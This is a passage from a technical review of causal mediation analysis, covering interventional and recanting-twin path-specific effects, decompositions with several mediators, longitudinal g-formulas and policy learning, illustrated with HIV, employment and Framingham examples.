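The workshops change nobody's employment in the first half, and employment makes no difference to depression in the second, so the workshops prevent no one's depression by finding them a job. Yet they raise overall employment from 50 to 75 percent, and a job protects half of all people, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percentage points. With other numbers, this effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

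The same example shows that the parts need not add up to the total effect. The workshops help everyone in the second half and no one else, so the total effect is 50 points. The interventional direct effect is also 50 points, and adding the indirect effect of 12.5 points gives 62.5. The discrepancy comes from the booklet arm, where 37.5 percent of people actually avoid depression. Under a lottery, only 25 percent would, because employment in the first half would fall from 75 to 50 percent. Interventional effects add up to the difference in outcomes between two lotteries, which equals the total effect only in special cases.

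VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such counterexamples in 2017, arguing that they would arise only in extremely unusual settings, where nobody whose mediator responds to treatment also has an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles accepts that ruling out such settings solves the problem of false positives, but shows that the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign. Suppose the workshops get a tenth of people a job that saves them from depression. Another 40 percent would also avoid depression only with a job, but the workshops do not affect their employment. For the remaining half, a job makes no difference to depression, and the workshops cut their employment rate from 90 to 10 percent. The true indirect effect is a benefit of 10 percentage points, and nobody is harmed through employment. But overall employment falls by 30 points and a job protects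 half of all people, so the interventional effect is a harm of 15 points.

With independent noise, the interventional and natural effects agree if the mediator's average effect on the outcome does not depend on L. They also agree in the simple mediation graph when the treatment splits into separate components for M and Y, as Robins and Richardson proposed. But in both cases the natural effect is identifiable, so there is little reason to use a substitute.

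Letting the lottery depend on L does not repair the definition. Miles shows that if each person draws a mediator value under a' from people who share their L(a'), the effect equals the natural indirect effect and is again unidentifiable. If each person draws it from people who share their L(a) instead, the effect is identifiable, but its formula is the one for the effect along A→M→Y alone.

### Changing a distribution as a policy

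Miles doesn't dismiss interventional effects, which compare two policies that set the treatment and then set the distribution of the mediator. Miles gives the example of the HIV patients in Nigeria, taking an indirect effect of 0.0014 as if it were known exactly. If every patient took one drug combination, treatment would fail 0.14 percentage points more often with the adherence typical of that combination than with the adherence typical of the other, among patients with the same baseline traits. That difference would not be evidence that any patient's treatment failed because the drugs changed that patient's adherence.

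This reading works best in research on disparities. In 2014, VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a version that measures how outcomes in a disadvantaged group would change if, for example, its income distribution matched that of an advantaged group with the same covariates. The only intervention is on income, so nobody has to imagine assigning race or dividing it into components. Miles's test refers to what the mediator would have been under a different exposure, so it does not apply if a person's race cannot be set.

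However, the prediction depends on the lottery. A real employment programme would not assign jobs at random, and if it mainly reached the people who benefit most from work, its benefit would be larger than the interventional effect.

### Recanting twins

In 2023 Iván Díaz applied randomization to the recanting witness instead of the mediator, and Tat-Thang Vo and colleagues developed the approach further in 2026. Let T(a) be a random draw from the distribution of L(a) among people with the same baseline covariates. Díaz calls this draw a recanting twin. To study one route out of L, the analyst sends the person's own L along that route and the twin's value along the other:

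Effect along A→L→Y = E[Y(0, L(1), M(1, T(1)))] − E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, T(1)))]

Effect along A→L→M→Y = E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, L(1)))] − E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, L(0)))]

None of the expressions uses both L(0) and L(1) from the same person, so all of them can be identified from data if the noise terms are independent. The effects along A→Y and A→M→Y do not require a twin and keep their natural definitions. A fifth term, the remainder, makes the parts sum to the total effect.

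A recanting-twin effect is zero whenever its path does nothing for anyone, whatever value of L arrives by the other route. It also has the right sign if the path never helps some people and harms others. These are real advantages over the interventional indirect effect, but they do not make the twin effects equal to the natural ones. In the pair of models from Avin and colleagues, the effects are:

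| | Natural, model I | Natural, model II | Recanting twin, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→L→Y | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/9 |
| A→L→M→Y | 1/6 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Remainder | none | none | 0 |
| Total effect | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The sign is wrong in model I because the treatment raises L in a third of people and lowers it in the rest, so the guarantee does not apply. Model II is consistent with the rule about zero effects because its path has no effect when L→Y carries the baseline value, but would have one for a third of people if L→Y carried the value under treatment.

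*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, from July 2026, compares the two kinds of effect systematically. It proves that they are equal if the outcome follows a linear model in which L and M do not interact. The same holds for a log-linear model if one measures effects as ratios. With an interaction, the difference depends partly on the correlation between L(0) and L(1), which cannot be learned from any data.

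The data determine the combined natural effect along the two paths through L. The remainder is the difference between this combined effect and the sum of the two corresponding twin effects. If the remainder is not zero, at least one twin effect differs from its natural counterpart by at least half the remainder. The twin effects can differ from their natural counterparts even when the remainder is zero, as the table shows.

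For binary outcomes, the article also derives upper limits on the difference for each path. The simplest holds because the one unidentifiable average, E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(1)))], must lie between 0 and 1. In the pair of models this limit is 7/9 for both paths, which is too large to be useful. A second limit is often tighter but not always valid. Its proof assumes that changing L affects the same people whether M responds to their own L or to the twin's, which can fail when L and M interact. In some models this second limit is 0 although the true difference is 1/2.

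Bounding the natural effect directly can be more informative. In the job search illustration, the path A→L→M→Y adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to employment, and a job lowers the risk of depression by 16 points on average, so the recanting-twin effect along this path is a reduction of 0.96 points in that risk. The natural effect is a reduction of between 1.2 and 2.4 points, depending on how L(0) and L(1) are paired, so the twin effect is too small under every possible pairing.

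The article's results on sign and ranking when a path helps some people and harms others come from simulations, not proofs. In each of four scenarios with a continuous mediator, it tries 320 combinations of parameters and computes both kinds of effect:

| Disagreement between natural and recanting-twin effects | Share of settings, lowest to highest scenario |
|---|---|
| Ranking of the four paths by effect | 37.5% to 59.7% |
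| Sign of the effect along A→L→Y | 8.1% to 27.5% |
| Sign of the effect along A→L→M→Y | 18.4% to 36.7% |

Disagreements were generally more common when L(0) and L(1) were negatively correlated, and the size of the remainder did not predict them. When both L and the outcome were binary, effects with opposite signs usually differed by less than 0.05, so some of the reversals would hardly matter in practice. The parameter values do not come from real studies, so an analyst cannot use the percentages to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer. The percentages still show that it would be unwise to use recanting-twin effects to decide which path deserves the most attention.

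### Path effects as transferred information

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, redefine the effects more radically. They treat each arrow as a channel that carries information from one variable to the next. Their path intervention sends a new treatment value along one chosen path, while every other arrow carries the value it actually had. The variables on the path get fresh, independent noise, as if they belonged to a different person. A product formula gives the result even if there is a recanting witness.

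Gong and Zhu find it paradoxical that measuring an extra variable can make an effect unidentifiable. Their example has the same graph as the pair of models above, and they argue that without L it would be an ordinary mediation graph with an identifiable direct effect. But the direct effect is not identifiable in the smaller graph either, because leaving L out makes it a hidden common cause of M and Y.

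Fresh noise also makes it important to choose the right comparison. For untreated people in either model, sending A = 1 along A→L→M→Y raises the average outcome by 1/18, from their actual average of 15/18 to 16/18. But sending A = 0 along the same path raises it to 17/18, even though they already have A = 0, because the new noise breaks the link between L and M. The effect of the path is −1/18 when measured against 17/18 instead of the actual average.

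## Several mediators and the many ways to divide one effect, from 2015

A confounder that the treatment affects is also a mediator, and researchers often want to study it in its own right. In the job search trial, they might ask how much of the workshops' benefit comes from greater confidence (L), how much from finding work (M) and how much from neither. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2015), Daniel, De Stavola, Cousens and Vansteelandt showed that such questions can have many correct answers. This problem is separate from identification because it would remain even if we knew exactly how every person would respond.

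### Four routes and 24 orders

If L affects M, four routes lead from the workshops (A) to depression (Y). Each can carry the baseline value 0 or the new value 1, so the general counterfactual is

Y(a1, L(a2), M(a3, L(a4)))

where a1 is the value sent along A→Y, a2 along A→L→Y, a3 along A→M→Y and a4 along A→L→M→Y. To divide the total effect, the analyst starts with four zeros and changes them to ones, one at a time. Each route's contribution is the change in the average outcome when it is switched. The contributions always add up to the total effect, but there are 4! = 24 possible orders. Any of the other three routes may already be on when a given route is switched, so its contribution has 2³ = 8 versions.

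With one mediator there are two routes, which can be ordered in two ways, giving the two decompositions into pure and total effects. With n mediators in a known causal order there are 2ⁿ routes, which can be ordered in (2ⁿ)! ways. Three mediators give 40,320 orders, and Zhou (2020) points out in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* that each route's effect then has 128 versions.

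The versions differ when routes interact. This example uses new figures for the job search trial. Everyone who attends the workshops becomes confident, and nobody who gets the booklet does. Without the workshops or confidence, 20 percent of people find work. The workshops double that rate in ways unrelated to confidence, and confidence doubles it again. People with neither confidence nor a job have a 30 percent chance of avoiding depression, and confidence adds 10 percentage points. A job adds 20 points for people who got the booklet and 40 for people who attended the workshops, perhaps because the workshops help them choose suitable jobs.

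With the booklet, 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 34 percent avoid depression. With the workshops, 30 + 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 72 percent do, so the total effect is 38 points. Switching A→Y first raises the figure to 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 38 percent, so A→Y contributes 4 points. Switching A→M→Y next raises it to 46, then A→L→M→Y raises it to 62, and A→L→Y raises it to 72. The table compares this order with two others.

| Order of switching | A→Y | A→M→Y | A→L→M→Y | A→L→Y |
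|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→Y, A→M→Y, A→L→M→Y, A→L→Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| A→M→Y, A→L→M→Y, A→Y, A→L→Y | 16 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| A→L→M→Y, A→Y, A→M→Y, A→L→Y | 8 | 16 | 4 | 10 |

The direct route accounts for 11 percent of the effect in the first row and 42 percent in the second. Three of the routes each double what employment contributes, so whichever of the three comes last gets the most credit. A→L→Y does not interact with the others, so it contributes 10 points in any order.

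An analyst could avoid choosing an order by measuring each route with all the others at baseline. Jeffrey Albert and Suchitra Nelson did this in 2011 and expressed each result as a proportion of the sum of the results. In the example, the results are 4, 4, 4 and 10, which add up to 22, while the total effect is 38. The other 16 points arise only when routes work together. Daniel and colleagues therefore warn that these proportions are not shares of the total effect.

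### Which contributions data can determine

If the noise terms are independent and nothing is confounded, the recanting witness criterion implies that the average of the general counterfactual is identifiable from data only when a2 = a4. Four of the eight versions of the effect along A→Y are therefore identifiable, as are four of the eight along A→M→Y, but none are along A→L→Y or A→L→M→Y. Switching the two routes through L together leaves three routes, which can be switched in six orders, and each route's contribution is identifiable in every order.

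To estimate the remaining versions, Daniel and colleagues add a sensitivity parameter, κ. Their model assumes that L is normally distributed given the treatment and covariates, with noise made up of two parts. One part is the same whether or not a person is treated, and the other is drawn separately for each treatment condition. The shared part makes up a proportion κ² of the noise variance, so κ² is also the correlation between L(0) and L(1) among people with the same covariates. The analyst tries several values of κ, from 0 (independence) to 1 (rank preservation). The model doesn't allow negative correlations.

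Their application uses 1,275 men from a study in Izhevsk, Russia. The treatment is heavy drinking, defined as more than 10 litres of pure alcohol in the previous year, and the outcome is systolic blood pressure. The first mediator is body mass index (BMI), and the second is GGT, a liver enzyme that BMI is known to affect. They fit regressions for BMI, GGT and blood pressure that include all interactions among drinking and the two mediators, adjusting for age, socioeconomic status and smoking, and then simulate the counterfactuals.

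Heavy drinking raised blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95 percent confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). At κ = 1, the eight versions of the direct effect ranged from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg, and the versions of the effect through GGT alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg. The estimated effects were about −0.4 mmHg through BMI alone and −0.1 mmHg through BMI and then GGT, and neither differed clearly from zero. Reducing κ to 0 changed the estimates by only about 0.2 mmHg.

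Because the data showed little sign of interaction, all 24 decompositions looked much the same, and any one of them would have supported the same conclusion about which routes matter most. Sampling error created much more uncertainty than the choice of decomposition, with confidence intervals for the direct effect running from about 1.4 to 9 mmHg. Measurement error is another concern, because GGT is a good marker of how much a person really drinks. If men misreported their drinking, some of the direct effect could appear to run through GGT.

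### Blocks, sequences, lotteries and averages

The simplest way to reduce the number of answers is to treat the mediators as one block, which *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects* (Lin and VanderWeele, 2017) describes as common practice. This gives one effect through L or M and one through neither. It does not require knowing whether L affects M or the reverse, and L and M may share a hidden cause. But it cannot separate the effect through confidence from the effect through employment, and there are still two orders in which to switch the block and the direct path. In the example, the direct effect is 4 points if switched first and 16 if switched last.

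With K ordered mediators, a sequential decomposition keeps more detail by dividing the effect into K + 1 identifiable parts, one for each arrow out of the treatment. Switching A→Y, then A→M→Y, then both routes through L gives 4, 8 and 26 points. The reverse order gives 16, 8 and 14. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends this approach over measuring each part against an all-baseline reference when calculating proportions of the total. The proportions still depend on the order, and *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) describes its own sequence as just one valid partition. Sequential decomposition also requires the correct causal order of the mediators and no hidden common cause between them.

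Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, drop both requirements by using random draws in place of each person's own mediator values. Their decomposition has four parts:

- The direct effect compares the two treatments while drawing L and M together from their joint baseline distribution.
- The effect through L changes the distribution of L from baseline to treatment, while drawing M separately from its baseline distribution.
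- The effect through M changes the distribution of M in the same way, with L drawn separately from its distribution under treatment.
- The remainder captures the treatment's effect on how L and M depend on each other.

The parts add up to the total effect and need no cross-world assumption. In the example they are 4, 10, 24 and 0. Their sizes still depend on the order of switching. Moving the direct effect to the end would change the 4 to 16 and the 24 to 12.

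The remainder can be large. Vansteelandt and Daniel studied 29,580 women with breast cancer in northern England. One year after diagnosis, 95.9 percent of women from affluent areas were alive, compared with 93.2 percent of the others. The mediators were age and cancer stage at diagnosis (L) and whether the woman had major surgery (M). After adjustment for region and year of diagnosis, the gap was 2.8 percentage points:

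| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Sequential | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Through neither mediator | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Through age and stage | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Through surgery | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Through the dependence of surgery on age and stage | no separate part | 0.7 |

Advanced cancer made major surgery less likely, especially for women outside affluent areas. Vansteelandt and Daniel interpret the last row as the gain in survival if surgery depended on age and stage for these women in the same way as for women in affluent areas. The sequential analysis does not estimate this gain separately, and someone who read only its third row might conclude that treatment decisions hardly mattered. Vansteelandt and Daniel present the analysis mainly as an illustration, and it reduces both treatment and social position to two categories.

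Miles showed that a lottery can create spurious indirect effects, and the remainder also offsets these. Suppose tobacco smoke before birth causes asthma only in children with a certain genotype, and a programme reduces smoking only among mothers whose children lack that genotype. The interventional effect through smoking is not zero, but the remainder cancels it.

One can average over all 24 orders instead of choosing one. Each route is switched first in 6 orders and last in 6, and each of its other six versions occurs in 2. The average therefore gives a weight of 1/4 to the first and last versions and 1/12 to each of the others. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties that together only the Shapley value has. The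 shares add up to the total, a member who never changes anything gets zero, members with identical contributions get equal shares, and the shares are linear in the winnings.

In the example, the average is 10 points for A→L→Y and about 9.3 for each of the others. The symmetry is appealing, but Daniel and colleagues know of no experiment that these averages would describe when there are two or more mediators. Averaging still requires κ, and the results depend on how the analyst groups the routes. If the analyst treats the mediators as one block, the direct effect averages 10 points instead of about 9.3.

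A much larger discrepancy appears in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which analysed LEADER, a trial that gave 9,340 people with type 2 diabetes either liraglutide or a placebo. Before dying, a patient may have a cardiovascular event, a microvascular event (kidney or eye damage), both in either order, or neither. For each step between these states, the analysis can use the risk observed in either arm.

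| Survival gained by 54 months | Other steps at placebo risk | Other steps at liraglutide risk | Averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from no event to cardiovascular event to death | 0.463 months | 0.460 months | 0.228 months |
| First step of that path only | 0.364 months | 0.345 months | 0.354 months |

The total gain was 0.361 months, so the path's share is either 128 percent or 63 percent. The path shares its first step with the one on which a microvascular event follows the cardiovascular one. Switching either path alone therefore includes the whole benefit of that step, while averaging divides it between them. The estimates for the step are much more consistent, so it is safer to say that fewer first cardiovascular events account for about the whole gain than to give a percentage for the path. That statement still describes a hypothetical combination of risks from the two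 arms, which Deng and colleagues distinguish from an intervention on a biological mechanism.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) reports interactions as separate components. In the example, one could report the 22 points that the routes produce separately and the 16 that they produce only together. This avoids crediting a joint benefit to any single route. However, four routes can interact in 11 combinations, and the figures still depend on using the booklet as the baseline.

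### When the order of the mediators is unknown

Analysts can choose the order of switching, but they need to know whether L affects M, and researchers who measure both at the same time often don't. A sequential analysis with the wrong causal direction adjusts for the wrong variables. Averaging over orders of switching does not help, because the list of routes is still wrong.

When the order of the mediators is unknown, the block and interventional methods still work, but the interventional effects are ambiguous. If confidence affects employment, the effect through employment includes A→L→M→Y. If employment affects confidence instead, the effect through confidence includes A→M→L→Y. The estimates are the same either way. *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk* (2026) recommends interventional effects when the order is unknown or of no scientific interest. This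 is reasonable as long as readers don't interpret them as effects of single routes. *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling* (2026) defines its effects relative to a numbering of the mediators. It suggests reporting the effects for several plausible numberings or their average, but treats the average only as a descriptive summary.

### What a share can mean

The claim that 42 percent of an effect is "due to" a path is clear only if we know which other paths were on. As with total and pure effects for one mediator, the 42 percent for A→Y is the share of the effect that would be lost by blocking that path alone, and the 11 percent is the share that the path would produce by itself.

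Neither figure adds up across paths. In the example, blocking A→Y loses 16 points, and so does blocking A→M→Y, but blocking both loses 24 points instead of 32. Averaged shares do add up, but they don't predict the result of blocking or adding a path. Percentages can be useful when the versions nearly agree, as in Izhevsk. When they don't, a ranking of paths may reflect the order of switching more than how the treatment works, so a report should give the range of versions or say which other paths were on.

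## Repeated treatments and confounders that treatment affects, from 2017

The treatments discussed so far are given only once, but many treatments last for months or years. Patients' health changes during that time, partly because of the treatment, and these changes influence what doctors prescribe next, how patients behave and how well they do. Confounders affected by treatment are therefore normal in these cases, as they are for an artificial agent that acts over many steps.

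### Two periods of treatment

Suppose HIV patients take either old or new drugs in each of two half-year periods. The variables, in time order, are the first drugs (A₁), adherence in the first period (M₁), severe side effects at six months (L₁), the second drugs (A₂), adherence in the second period (M₂) and whether the virus is suppressed at the end of the year (Y). Each variable may affect every later one, so side effects can influence the next prescription, later adherence and the outcome.

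We compare a year on the new drugs with a year on the old ones. This comparison sets both A₁ and A₂, so we exclude paths that run through A₂, such as A₁→L₁→A₂→Y. With independent noise, the test for a recanting witness is the same as for one treatment. An open path and a blocked path must not start with the same arrow.

| Open paths | Recanting witnesses | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| All paths through M₁ or M₂ (natural indirect effect) | L₁ | No |
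| All paths through M₂ | M₁ and L₁ | No |
| A₁→L₁→M₂→Y only | L₁ | No |
| All paths that start with A₁→M₁, A₁→M₂ or A₂→M₂ | None | Yes |
| A₁→M₂→Y and A₂→M₂→Y | None | Yes |
| All paths that start with A₁→L₁ | None | Yes |

Early adherence is part of the mediator in the first question, but it becomes a recanting witness if the question is only about later adherence. Each further period adds another health state that can be a recanting witness.

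A stronger assumption can make the natural direct effect identifiable despite a recanting witness. In *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies*, van der Laan and Petersen (2004) asked how much HIV drugs raise immune cell counts other than by reducing the amount of virus. They assumed that, among patients with the same baseline traits, the drugs' effect at any fixed virus level is unrelated to the level a patient would have without treatment. The natural direct effect is then a weighted average of controlled direct effects, which data can identify even when treatment affects a confounder. But the assumption is still cross-world, so no trial could confirm it.

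### Adherence to HIV drugs in Nigeria

In *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), Miles, Shpitser and colleagues chose a path that avoids the problem. They used records of 48,345 adults in Nigeria who started one of five standard drug combinations between 2004 and 2010 under PEPFAR, a US programme against AIDS. The treatment A is the combination a patient started on. L is toxicity at six months and adherence until then, defined as whether the patient had pills for at least 95 percent of the days, based on pharmacy refills. M is adherence over the next six months, measured the same way. Y is virologic failure, meaning the drugs did not suppress the virus.

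The path is A→M→Y, which covers influences on later adherence such as the number of pills and rules about meals, but not toxicity or early adherence. The formula is the one from Shpitser's HIV example, averaged over patients' baseline covariates, with the less effective of two drug combinations as the reference treatment. It again allows hidden biological traits to affect both toxicity and failure, but not the choice of drugs or later adherence. A trial could approximate the effect by changing only the packaging. One combination required one or two pills a day on an empty stomach, and another required three pills without that restriction. Researchers could give some patients the second combination in the form of the first.

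The most effective combination included tenofovir and efavirenz, and the next best had zidovudine in place of tenofovir. Adherence along this path accounted for about 10 percent of the difference between them on the log risk ratio scale. In other comparisons, the effect through adherence favored the less effective drugs. For example, patients on zidovudine and lamivudine had fewer failures with efavirenz as their third drug than with nevirapine, but adherence accounted for −24 percent of that difference.

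Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *On semiparametric estimation of a path-specific effect*, repeated the analysis with CD4 immune cell count as the outcome. By that measure nevirapine was the better third drug, and adherence explained 44 percent of its advantage. The share explained by adherence changed sign because the overall advantage switched from efavirenz to nevirapine. Adherence favoured nevirapine in both analyses, since 61 percent of patients on the nevirapine combination adhered in the second half-year, compared with 53 percent on the efavirenz combination.

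These percentages are also uncertain because the analysis had to impute much of the data. Only 9,931 patients had complete records, and 42 percent had no result for virologic failure. The ranking of the five combinations changed when only the complete records were used.

### The mediational g-formula

Researchers often want the whole effect through adherence, including the part that arises because side effects make patients skip doses. Since that natural effect is not identifiable, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017), in *Mediation analysis with time varying exposures and mediators*, extended interventional effects to repeated treatments. Let a = (a₁, a₂) be one treatment history and a' another. G(a') is an adherence history for both periods, drawn at random from those that people with the same baseline covariates would have under a'. Leaving out the covariates,

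E[Y(a, G(a'))] = Σ_m₁ Σ_m₂ E[Y(a, m₁, m₂)] P(M₁(a') = m₁, M₂(a') = m₂)

The ordinary g-formula then supplies each factor:

E[Y(a, m₁, m₂)] = Σ_l P(l | a₁, m₁) E[Y | a₁, a₂, m₁, m₂, l]

P(M₁(a') = m₁, M₂(a') = m₂) = P(m₁ | a₁') Σ_l' P(l' | a₁', m₁) P(m₂ | a₁', a₂', m₁, l')

Substituting these factors gives the mediational g-formula. Side effects appear in it twice, as l under one treatment and l' under the other, but the formula does not depend on how the two values are related within a patient.

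In an invented example, 50 percent of patients on the old drugs and 80 percent of those on the new ones adhere in the first period. Severe side effects then occur in 40 percent of adherent patients on the old drugs and 20 percent of all other patients. Among patients who adhered in the first period, 90 percent of those without side effects and 40 percent of those with them adhere in the second. Among patients who did not adhere in the first period, 35 percent of those without side effects and 10 percent of those with them adhere in the second. On the new drugs, the chance of suppression is 35 percent with no adherence and no side effects. Each period of adherence adds 30 percentage points, and side effects subtract 25.

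The share of patients on the old drugs who adhere in both periods is first-period adherence times second-period adherence, averaged over side effects: 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.35. If patients on the new drugs had to adhere in both periods, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90 percent would reach suppression. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Periods with adherence | Share on old drugs | Share on new drugs | Suppression on new drugs if assigned this history |
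|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35% | 64% | 90% |
| First only | 15% | 16% | 60% |
| Second only | 15% | 6% | 60% |
| Neither | 35% | 14% | 30% |

With everyone on the new drugs, suppression would be 75 percent if a lottery assigned adherence histories from the new drugs and 60 percent if it assigned histories from the old drugs. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 15 percentage points.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen require that, given the recorded past, each period has no unmeasured confounding between treatment and outcome, mediator and outcome, or treatment and mediator. They do not require cross-world independence. If there is no L₁ and the noise terms are independent, the formula also gives the natural effects. Otherwise, Miles's objections to lotteries still apply.

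### Mediators after death

Randomly drawing a whole mediator history fails if patients can die during the study. Zheng and van der Laan (2017), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Time-varying Mediators and Exposures*, point out that a patient who is alive under one treatment could be matched to someone who has died under the other, and a dead person has no value for a mediator such as adherence. They instead draw the mediator one period at a time, from people who had the other treatment but share the patient's own history so far, so a living patient's value always comes from someone who is also alive. The data must contain such people, which can be a problem if one treatment leads to histories that are rare under the other.

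This changes the question. In the two-period example, E[Y(a, G(a'))] is replaced by

Σ_m₁ Σ_l Σ_m₂ E[Y | a₁, a₂, m₁, m₂, l] P(m₂ | a₁', a₂', m₁, l) P(l | a₁, m₁) P(m₁ | a₁')

There is now only one l, the patient's own. This is the edge g-formula for the paths that go directly from a treatment to adherence, so the indirect effect leaves out A₁→L₁→M₂→Y. In the example, the indirect effect is 13.5 points instead of 15 because it doesn't count the adherence gained by avoiding side effects.

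Zheng and van der Laan's direct and indirect effects add up to the ordinary total effect, which the lottery version does not guarantee. But identifying these effects requires the stronger assumption that nothing unmeasured confounds the treatment or the mediator with any later covariate, even one that does not affect the final outcome.

In *Mediation analysis for a survival outcome with time-varying exposures, mediators, and confounders*, Lin, Young and colleagues (2016) adapted the mediational g-formula to survival outcomes and applied it to the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town. They estimated that smoking 30 cigarettes a day for ten years multiplies the risk of death by 2.34 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 3.70), and that about 8 percent of this effect (interval 1 to 19 percent) runs through coronary artery disease.

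### Estimators that tolerate wrong models

With many covariates, few patients share any exact combination of values, so analysts must fit models for the probabilities in these formulas. The Nigerian analysis needed models for toxicity and early adherence, for later adherence, and for failure. If one of these models is wrong, plugging its predictions into the formula can give a biased answer, even with a very large sample.

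A simpler problem shows how to reduce this risk. Suppose we want the failure rate if everyone took drug A, and an outcome model predicts 12 percent. We can check the model on the patients who took drug A, giving more weight to the kinds of patients who seldom take it so that the group resembles the whole population. If 9 percent of this weighted group fail, we subtract the 3-point error from the prediction. This corrects a wrong outcome model if the weights are right. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero within every kind of patient, so the correction averages zero even with wrong weights. The estimate is therefore consistent (it approaches the true value as the sample grows) if either the outcome model or the weights are right.

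The 2017 article by Miles and colleagues applies corrections of this kind to the effect along A→M→Y. Their estimator is consistent if any two of the following are right:

- the model for which treatment patients get,
- the models for the mediator M,
- the models for L and the outcome.

In 1,000 simulated data sets of 5,000 people, three simpler estimators were each biased under at least one choice of which models were wrong. The combined estimator stayed close to the truth on average, but it was less precise than two of the simpler ones.

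The corrections also help when every model is slightly wrong, because the remaining bias depends on products of two models' errors, and two errors of 10 percent have a product of only 1 percent. This lets analysts use flexible machine-learning methods, whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. The corrections protect only against errors in the fitted models, not against hidden confounding or a failure of cross-world independence. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* allows for hidden confounding but requires valid proxies. Given those, its estimator is consistent if any one of four combinations of bridge functions is right.

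### Smoking, body mass index and blood pressure

*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, from October 2026, extends these methods to any number of treatment occasions. Each treatment may be followed by a different number of mediators and covariates, in any known order. The analyst specifies which treatment history each variable responds to. Under the independent-error model, the edge g-formula identifies the effect if each variable has to respond to only one history. The data must also include people with the required treatments at each relevant combination of earlier values.

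The article offers two estimators. The first models the distribution of every intermediate variable. It groups the models by the treatment history they use, with the treatment models as a separate group, and stays consistent if one group is wrong. The second avoids modelling distributions, which is difficult for continuous variables such as body mass index (BMI). To compare how common a BMI of 27 is among smokers and nonsmokers, for instance, it uses how common smoking is among people with a BMI of 27. For a single treatment, Bayes' rule gives

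P(m | A = 1, l) / P(m | A = 0, l) = (odds of A = 1 given m and l) / (odds of A = 1 given l)

This second estimator requires either the model for past treatment or the regression for the outcome to be correct at each intermediate variable. A similar either-or condition applies at each treatment.

In simulations with deliberately oversimplified regressions, the share of 95 percent confidence intervals containing the true value fell to 88 percent at a sample size of 8,000, because the intervals narrowed while the bias remained. With Super Learner, which combines several machine-learning methods, the share was 94 percent at that size and about 92 percent in smaller samples.

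The article then applies the second estimator to 2,850 Framingham participants, with repeated measurements of smoking and BMI, to compare sustained smoking with sustained nonsmoking. For the effect through BMI, it lets each BMI measurement respond to smoking, but uses the nonsmoking history for smoking's direct effects on the other covariates and blood pressure.

| Effect on systolic blood pressure, mm Hg (95% confidence interval) | Simple regressions | Super Learner |
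|---|---|---|
| Total | −4.65 (−16.53 to 7.22) | 0.13 (−0.91 to 1.16) |
| Through BMI | −1.82 (−3.18 to −0.47) | −0.65 (−1.19 to −0.12) |
| Other paths | −2.83 (−13.96 to 8.30) | 0.78 (−0.14 to 1.70) |

Both methods suggest that smoking slightly lowers blood pressure through BMI, which would make sense if smokers weigh less. But the estimates differ by a factor of almost three, and neither method shows a clear total effect. The analysis also excludes everyone who died or dropped out before the final examination. If smoking killed people with high blood pressure, the surviving smokers would have lower blood pressure than smokers in general. The article's sensitivity analysis cannot show how much cross-world dependence would change the result, because it covers only discrete variables and BMI is continuous.

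## Choosing policies under path-specific constraints, from 2018

From about 2018, researchers also used path-specific effects to choose a policy, which is a rule d that assigns an action based on a person's recorded traits C. The effect along chosen paths can be the goal or a constraint. For example, a doctor may want the drug with the best chemical action, leaving aside how faithfully patients take it. An employer may want to hire the best workers without letting an applicant's sex affect the decision along unfair paths.

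The doctor's rule sets the treatment A, and only some of its paths count towards the goal. With a' as a reference treatment, the problem is

maximize over d: E[Y(d(C), M(a'))]

In the employer's problem, A is a trait that applicants already have, and the rule sets a later decision D. The whole outcome counts, but the effect of A along forbidden paths must stay within a tolerance τ:

maximize over d: E[Y(d)], subject to −τ ≤ effect of A along forbidden paths ≤ τ

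### Treatment rules that leave out adherence

Suppose that patients of one type can take either of two HIV drugs.

| | Share who adhere | Suppression if adherent | Suppression if not | Suppression overall | Suppression with reference adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference drug | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% | 76% |
| New drug | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 86% |

The path-specific rule favors the new drug, while a rule based on the total effect favors the reference drug. A clinic that followed the path-specific rule without improving adherence would lower suppression from 76 to 70 percent. The rule is useful only if the clinic can raise adherence to the reference level, for example by supervising doses.

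Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, developed ways to learn such rules from patient records. For a single decision, the target is

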